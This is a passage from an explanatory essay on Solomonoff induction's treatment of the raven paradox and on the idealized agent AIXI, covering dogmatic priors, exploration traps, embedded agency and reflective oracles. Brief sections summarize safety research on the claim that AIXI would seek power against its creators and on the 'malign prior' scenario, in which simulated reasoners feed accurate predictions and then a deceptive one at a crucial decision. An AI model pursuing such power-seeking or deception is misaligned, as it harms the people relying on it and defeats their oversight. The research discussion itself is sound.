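AD is therefore about 2^(-K(t)) times D, while BC is about 2^(-K(t)). As D shrinks, AD falls below BC and stays there. From then on, only programs that have stopped printing can lower belief in the law.

Theorem 8 shows that black ravens count against "all ravens are black" infinitely often under M. The proof constructs a program around a large but simple number n. The program prints the sequence correctly up to step n. Before each later symbol, it searches for a description of the current step number t that is shorter than log₂ t bits, and prints the symbol only if it finds one. Some number between n and 4n has no such description, so the program searches forever at that step.

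The program only has to encode n, which is simple, whereas a program in class B has to encode the more complex number t. Suppose n is 2^1000 and can be described in 30 bits. Then, ignoring constants, DE is at least about 2^(-60), while BC is at most about 2^(-1000). The next observation eliminates the stalled programs, and belief in the law goes down.

This happens whatever the next object is. If the sequence consists entirely of black ravens, each drop violates Nicod's criterion. Belief still tends to 1, because the drops become small enough for the gains to outweigh them.

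Class E is empty under the normalized prior because none of the probability goes missing. By Theorem 11, every observation after some point in a computable sequence confirms the law under this prior. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes another way to repair M, due to Péter Gács, which removes the contribution of every program that prints only a finite string. Class E is then empty too, so the same comparison of AD with BC rules out the law's probability dropping infinitely often.

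Theorem 7 concerns a hypothetical black raven. Suppose the actual sequence is green apples forever, but the object at step t were a black raven instead. The programs that print this raven at step t have a total weight of about 2^(-K(t)), and a fixed share of that weight belongs to programs that later print a non-black raven. If that share is at least one in a thousand, belief in "all ravens are black" can't exceed 99.9% after seeing the raven. But belief along the actual sequence tends to 1, so it eventually stays above 99.9%, and from then on a black raven would lower it.

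The theorem holds for M and for the normalized prior, and covers any computable sequence in which something other than a black raven keeps appearing. It wouldn't apply to a record of ravens only, where the one possible surprise is a non-black raven, which refutes the law. A black shoe in the run of apples would have the same effect as a black raven, because any break in the pattern makes further exceptions more probable.

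Leike and Hutter construct a sequence on which belief in the law drops infinitely often, even under the normalized prior. They begin with apples, insert a black raven at a step where it disconfirms the law, return to apples until another black raven would disconfirm it, and repeat. Theorem 11 rules out infinitely many such drops on a computable sequence, so this sequence is not computable.

None of these theorems depends on the reference machine, because the proofs allow for any constant factor by going far enough along the sequence. But the theorems don't specify how far that is, and on some machines it may be further than anyone will ever observe.

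They also do not cover random samples, which most people have in mind when they discuss ravens. Leike and Hutter consider objects drawn independently, with equal chances of a black raven, a black non-raven and a non-black non-raven. A program that departs from this record no longer incurs a special penalty, because the other permitted objects were just as probable as the one that appeared. AD, DE and BC all shrink at the same rate, and whether a given observation confirms the law depends on the machine, the objects that happen to be drawn, or both.

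### Surprise at simple numbers

The factor 2^(-K(t)) also has an odd effect on predictions about the next raven. In a record of ravens only, M's probability for a 0 (a non-black raven) after n ones is 2^(-K(n)), up to constant factors. The lower bound holds because a program that prints n ones and then a zero needs little more than a description of n.

Hutter proved the other half in 2007. A sequence can begin with only one string of the form "n ones, then a zero", so the probabilities of these strings under M add up to at most 1. An algorithm can also approximate those probabilities from below. Any list of weights with these two properties gives each n at most a constant times 2^(-K(n)), because otherwise we could use the weights to describe some n in fewer than K(n) bits, which is impossible by the definition of K.

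The complexity of n doesn't rise steadily as n grows. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that an exception is more probable after 1,000,000 black ravens than after 982,093, because 1,000,000 has a shorter description. If the descriptions differ by ten bits, the exception is about a thousand times more probable, ignoring constant factors.

They defend these peaks by arguing that simple numbers are more significant in nature and technology. For example, embryonic cells double at each division, and some plants arrange their leaves in Fibonacci numbers. They add that people rarely know exactly how many ravens they have seen, and averaging over the possible counts would smooth out the peaks. That explains why our expectations don't jump at a million, but it doesn't apply to a predictor with an exact record. In any case, the peaks do little damage because the total error in predicting the next raven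 is finite.

Doubting the law itself means allowing for an exception at any later step, however distant. Some enormous numbers have short descriptions, so a short program can print 10^100 black ravens and then a non-black one. No feasible number of observations would rule that program out or reduce its weight relative to the program that prints black ravens forever.

Leike and Hutter state that the remaining doubt about the law at step t is at least a constant times 2^(-m(t)), where m(t) is the lowest complexity of any number from t upwards. Because m grows more slowly than any unbounded computable function, the doubt shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero. By comparison, the treatise's prior that puts half its weight on the law leaves a doubt of only 1/(n + 2) after n black ravens.

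Leike's thesis applies the slow rate to predictions of the next symbol, which can't be right, because errors that shrank so slowly would add up to infinity. The predictor can predict the colour of the next raven very reliably long before it assigns a high probability to there never being an exception.

### Is Nicod's criterion at fault?

Leike and Hutter conclude that Nicod's criterion is false as a general principle, so violating it is no fault in Solomonoff induction. Their main example comes from Good (1967), in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*. Good wrote about crows, but ravens will do. We know that we live in one of two worlds:

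| | Black ravens | White ravens | Other birds | Chance that a random bird is a black raven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 | About 0.01% |
| World 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | About 0.1% |

The law is true only in World 1. If we start with even odds and a randomly chosen bird turns out to be a black raven, the odds become about ten to one in favour of World 2, so belief in the law falls from 50% to about 9%.

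Good also explained why the criterion seems true. When we observe a black raven, we learn that the bird is a raven and that it is black. Given that it is a raven, its blackness always favours the law, though here only by a factor of 1.001. But finding a raven at all can count for or against the law, and here it favours World 2 by about ten to one.

In *On Nicod's Condition, Rules of Induction and the Raven Paradox*, Afshar and Sunehag (2013) suggest that people confuse Nicod's criterion with reasoning by analogy. Seeing a black raven should make it more probable that another bird, already known to be a raven, is black too. That can be true even when the sighting makes "all ravens are black" less probable.

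Hempel (1967), in *The White Shoe*, replied that Good had changed the question. He read Nicod's criterion as being about a black raven considered alone, without any information about two worlds. Good answered in 1968 by imagining an infinitely intelligent newborn baby who thinks that ravens probably don't exist. If they don't, the law is trivially true. But if the baby discovered a black raven, it would have to take seriously the possibility that some ravens aren't black. Fitelson and Hawthorne find this unconvincing, because Good had no theory of what a mind without background knowledge should believe. They think Patrick Maher met Hempel's challenge in 2004, with a counterexample based on a prior meant to represent having no such knowledge.

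Afshar and Sunehag doubt that Hempel's restriction helps, because a prior can have the same effects as background knowledge. Believing from the start that World 2 probably has more ravens is much like having been told so. A uniform prior over all possible worlds rules out learning, as in the urn example, even if it seems free of such beliefs.

Solomonoff's prior is a natural candidate for the beliefs of Good's baby, but the 2015 theorems don't settle Hempel's version of the question, which assumes no background knowledge. The drops in belief that occur on every machine come after a long record of observations, and that record is background knowledge. Only the constructed example concerns a first observation, and it depends on the choice of machine.

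Good's example refutes Nicod's criterion as a universal rule, but it doesn't show that every violation is reasonable. The counterfactual raven of Theorem 7 is easy to defend, because someone who has seen only apples for a very long time and then sees a raven has good reason to be less sure of what else may turn up. Leike and Hutter give a similar everyday case: a friend who collects atypical objects has a black raven in her collection. If we knew nothing else about ravens, we would hardly take this as evidence that all ravens are black.

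The endless drops in Theorem 8 are harder to defend. They occur because M counts a record that has ended as one in which the law holds, so each new observation removes some support for the law by showing that the record has not ended yet. If records really can end, this makes some sense for a law about the record, because a longer record has more room for an exception. But whether someone keeps recording has no bearing on the colour of ravens. If the missing probability is merely a defect of M, so are these drops, and normalization removes them. Good's example does not justify them, because neither of his worlds involves a record that might stop.

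Leike and Hutter go too far when they also claim that Solomonoff induction avoids Hempel's conclusion because it violates Nicod's criterion. Rejecting the criterion removes the argument that green apples always confirm the law, but green apples may still confirm it in many cases. *The Raven and the Bayesian* objects more generally that pointing to black ravens that count against the law "does not go far enough" as a solution. Theorem 11 supports this objection, because under the normalized prior every observation from some point on confirms the law, including any green apples.

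The bounds on the five classes also show that, late in a computable sequence, each observation raises belief under the normalized prior by about 2^(-K(t)), up to constant factors, whether the object is a raven or an apple. Those factors could favor ravens by a fixed ratio, but the proofs don't show that they do. Leike and Hutter's paper seems to have received no published reply, and its university record lists three citations. Rathmanner and Hutter's hope that black ravens would confirm the law far more than apples do remains unproved, and for the random samples in Leike and Hutter's last example, it is not known which observations confirm the law.

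## From prediction to action: AIXI and the study of idealized agents, 2000 to 2026

Solomonoff's method is for predicting observations that the predictor does not influence. In 2000 Hutter extended it to an agent whose choices affect what it observes, and called the agent AIXI.

### How AIXI chooses

AIXI and its environment take turns. At each step t the agent sends an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. AIXI chooses each action as follows:

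1. Consider every program that reads actions and prints percepts. A program must print each percept before it reads the next action, so percepts can't depend on later actions.
2. Keep the programs that print the percepts received so far when given the actions taken so far, and weight each by 2^(-length).
3. Use the weighted programs to calculate the expected total reward of each available action, up to a final step m, assuming that the agent will also choose well later.
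4. Take the action with the highest total, receive the next percept and repeat.

In symbols, the weights define a mixture ξ, which does the work that M does in prediction:

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = sum of 2^(-length(p)) over all programs p that print e₁…eₘ when given a₁…aₘ

AIXI's action at step t is then the aₜ that maximizes

Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

Each Σ sums over the possible percepts, and each max picks the best action given the percepts before it. Many later papers drop the final time step and discount distant rewards instead.

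Rathmanner and Hutter cover AIXI in a few paragraphs. They suggest that optimal intelligence may be "nothing more than optimal inductive inference combined with optimal decision making". They call AIXI a gold standard for artificial intelligence, as they earlier called M a gold standard for induction. They add that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible under a definition of intelligence that Hutter and the computer scientist Shane Legg published in 2007.

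Nobody can build AIXI, because ξ is as incomputable as M. Safety researchers study it because its beliefs and goal are fully specified, so they can prove how it would fail. Some claims about it are still informal, such as the argument, repeated in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it.

### A belief the agent never tests

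Suppose an agent can stay where it is, for a reward of 0.5 per step, or leave, for a reward of 1 per step from then on. But the agent's prior assigns a probability of only 0.1 to this true hypothesis, and 0.9 to a trap in which leaving earns 0 forever. The expected reward for leaving is 0.1 per step, so the agent stays. Both hypotheses predict a reward of 0.5 for staying, so staying never changes their odds, and the agent never leaves.

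A predictor with a similar prior would soon recover, because its expectations don't affect the data it receives. If it gave 0.9 to "always 0" and 0.1 to "always 1", the first 1 in the data would eliminate "always 0".

This works only if the trap is permanent. If the agent could return after one step without reward, trying once would be worthwhile with more than nine steps left, because the small chance of a higher ongoing reward would outweigh the reward lost on that step.

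Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI can have the same problem even though its prior gives positive weight to every computable environment. They start with any computable policy (a rule that picks an action for every history) and a small number ε. They define an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The new prior gives weight 1/2 to this environment and ε/2 to the original ξ.

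While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the mixture make the same predictions, so the threatening environment keeps 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight. If receiving the highest possible reward at every step has a value of 1, departing from the policy is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). The agent therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic.

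The required change of reference machine is tiny by the standards of prediction. With ε = 0.01, an interpreter of about 7 bits can run the original machine's programs on the dogmatic one, which would raise the limit on a predictor's total error by about 5. Yet the same change can determine every action AIXI takes. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly guessed bit, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. An AIXI that maximizes only its next reward succeeds at this task, because the prospect of later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

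Leike and Hutter also construct a prior that makes AIXI indifferent between its actions. For an agent with two actions and a lifetime of m steps, they use a machine on which every program begins with m extra bits, one for each step. Each bit determines whether the machine swaps the two actions at that step. All combinations of swaps have equal weight, so the agent expects the same rewards whatever it does.

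These results undermine the treatise's claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence scores a policy by its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by ξ. AIXI gets the top score almost by definition if the test uses the same reference machine as the agent. On another machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum. Pareto optimality, which the treatise claimed for Bayesian predictors, doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies because every policy is Pareto optimal. If two policies differ, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever after the first policy's choice and 0 forever after the second's.

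Leike and Hutter say we should regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, which is reasonable but brings back the unsolved problem of defining a natural one. They also cite Laurent Orseau's earlier proof that AIXI fails to learn to act optimally in some computable environments. It fails because it explores too little. An agent that discounts the future would give up too much reward by testing everything, so it uses its prior to decide what not to test. In some classes of environment where the agent can always recover from a mistake, a sufficiently patient Bayesian agent does learn to act optimally.

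Extra exploration helps in general, but it is risky. Tor Lattimore designed an agent, BayesExp, whose average shortfall from the best available reward tends to zero in every computable environment, whichever machine it uses. To achieve this, it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent caught in an inescapable trap can still satisfy it. More exploration therefore doesn't always make an agent safer. But an agent that never tests a possible trap can't find out whether the trap is real, and so whether avoiding it was a mistake.

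### Could reasoners inside the prior manipulate it?

A dogmatic prior depends on an odd choice of machine. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that ordinary machines may have a related problem, because some short programs simulate worlds whose inhabitants would have reasons to mislead whoever uses the prior.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops the argument in detail. Solomonoff's prior depends on a program's length, not its running time, so a short program that simulates a whole universe can have more weight than a longer, faster program that prints the same thing. Suppose we use the prior to predict what a camera will record. One program that fits the record simulates our universe and prints what the camera records. It has to specify our laws of physics and then the camera's location, which may take many bits.

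Another program simulates a simpler universe, where intelligent life evolves, and prints what happens at some easily described place in it. The inhabitants might work out that people elsewhere base decisions on a prior that includes this simulated universe. If they cared about influencing those decisions, they could study our world and make the program's output match our camera's record. The program would then keep its weight as data came in. Just before an important decision, they could switch to a false prediction that served their aims.

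Xu estimates that such a universe could have a very short description. The Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid of cells, might need about 16 bytes, including a starting pattern and a rule for reading the output. Xu also guesses that the inhabitants would target only one universe in a million to one in a billion, choosing those where the local version of the prior favours their own universe, and only one decision in a thousand.

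Those savings come to 30 to 40 bits, while 16 bytes is 128 bits. The argument therefore also depends on the straightforward program needing many bits to specify our physics and the camera's location, and nobody knows how many bits these take.

One objection is that a program that gives accurate predictions and then deceptive ones must be longer than one that gives only accurate predictions. Xu replies that the program specifies a universe, and the switch to deception follows from what its inhabitants decide to do, so it needs no separate instruction. The error bounds don't rule this out, because they limit the total error but not when it occurs, and a single error at a crucial moment could be enough for the deception to work.

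A more serious difficulty is that the inhabitants might know too little to influence the predictions. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that beings in a computable universe can't compute Solomonoff's prior, or simulate anyone who does. They could study only people who use a computable substitute. A practical substitute would probably favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe full of irrelevant galaxies is extremely slow. A commenter on the post compared the inhabitants to one of ten experts advising a government, who can guess what will win the government's trust without simulating it. The inhabitants also can't see which part of their world the program prints, so they might not know how to change its predictions.

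In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) came to take the argument more seriously. Any predictor we could use would run on a computer somewhere in our universe, but Solomonoff's prior doesn't account for this. Under the prior, the observations could equally come from inside a star. The straightforward program therefore needs extra bits to specify an inhabited planet with a predictor on it. A program that produces the observations through simulators who care only about decision makers could omit most of those bits.

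Wyeth also lists many conditions that the other universe must meet. It has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants must care about universes they can never visit. The threat should also fade over time, because interventions are most probable at moments with short descriptions, and such moments become rarer. M similarly assigns more probability to an exception after a simple number of ravens. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

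Nobody has proved or refuted the argument, but it gives a reason not to infer from M's low total error that M would be safe to rely on for a single decision.

### An agent outside its own world

Neglecting the computer that makes the predictions is part of a larger problem with AIXI. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a program can generate, but AIXI is incomputable. A world that contains AIXI or a similar agent may therefore not be among the hypotheses, in which case realizability fails. AIXI also has no hypothesis in which an event in the world changes the rule it uses to choose actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game through buttons and has no reason to think the game is running their mind. An embedded agent would understand that it is part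 of the world it acts in.

Adding more hypotheses doesn't automatically help, because an agent that reasons about a class of hypotheses tends to be more powerful than anything in the class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only opponents who cooperate until a fixed step or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The best response is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's hypotheses include the other player's actual strategy. If we add the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains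 its own best responses.

Their solution uses a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced in *Reflective Oracles*. The oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program prints 1 greater than p?", including questions about programs that consult the same oracle. It must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

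This freedom prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will print 1 with probability above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers by a fair coin flip, the program prints 1 with probability exactly one half, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

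Leike and colleagues proved that if environments and agents can consult the same reflective oracle, the class of environments can contain the Bayesian agents that reason about it. They assumed finite sets of actions and percepts and a computable discount rate. They also proved that some reflective oracle is computable in the same weak sense as M's predictions, through estimates that eventually converge. Wyeth and Hutter consider this better than any known result for AIXI itself, but note that the agent still has unlimited computing power.

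Restoring realizability does not solve the exploration problem. In the game of matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues give both players dogmatic priors. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads and wins a third of the time. Either could win every round by changing its play, but neither does. Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this problem. They pick a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs, act for a while as if it were true, and then pick again. The probability that each agent's policy is nearly the best response to the others tends to 1.

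### Agents that predict themselves

A more direct way to embed AIXI is to put its own actions into the sequence and let M predict actions and percepts together. Wyeth and Hutter call this joint AIXI. They tested its beliefs under the worst possible sequence of actions in perhaps the simplest environment, where each reward equals the action just taken (0 or 1). For some action sequences, M's probability for the correct reward does not converge to 1.

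This failure comes from the probability that is missing because some programs stop printing. With the normalized prior, the probability of the correct percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment in Levin's class, including this one, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether anything similar holds when the environment involves chance. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that lead to the failure, so they haven't shown that it would behave badly.

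*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of such agents. Each agent's hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent, and a Solomonoff-style prior favours the simple ones. Reflective oracles again ensure that the true universe can be among the hypotheses.

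A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because one description can serve for both, so the prior gives it more probability. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under their prior, the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other. The agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

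Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. If the opponent's choice is independent, defecting always earns a higher reward. But if the agent assigns probability q to the opponent making the same choice, it expects 3q from cooperating and q + 4(1 − q) from defecting, so it cooperates when q is above 2/3. Two exact copies would cooperate, but the theorem guarantees only some shared information, which may be too little to bring q above 2/3.

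Meulemans and colleagues also prove that if these agents' hypotheses include the true universe, the agents converge to policies that are nearly the best according to their own beliefs. This is a weaker result than convergence to the policies that are actually best, because an agent may still be wrong about actions it never takes.

### What applies to trained systems

The exploration problem carries over most directly, because it doesn't depend on incomputability or on weights of 2^(-length). Leike and Hutter note that it affects Bayesian agents in general if we can choose their priors freely, and Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, extends the proof to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture itself. A trained system that collects its own data could keep a wrong estimate of what an action would do if it never tries that action. Unlike AIXI, though,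 it has developers who can give it records of what happened when others tried the action, or let it experiment in a simulation where mistakes are harmless.

The theorems about particular priors don't carry over directly to neural networks. No one can write down the prior implicit in a network's training, so no one can calculate how dogmatic it is. The manipulated-prior argument carries over even less well, because it relies on programs with no time limit, while a trained network has to produce each output with a fixed, modest amount of computation. The same commenter who compared the inhabitants to government experts suggested a looser parallel, in which a learning algorithm finds an efficient reasoner that has its own goals. We can't tell from the argument about Solomonoff's prior whether training does this, because that depends on how real learning algorithms work.

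Real systems are computable and run on hardware in the world, so they are not separate from their environment as AIXI is. Language-model agents are closer in one respect to the self-predicting agents. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a language-model agent uses a single network to predict both its observations and its own actions, and that several agents may be copies of the same model. But their results on cooperation don't yet apply to such agents, because the theory assumes that an agent plans using its predictions of the future. Developers typically use the pretrained predictor only as a starting point and then train it to repeat whatever earned rewards in the past.
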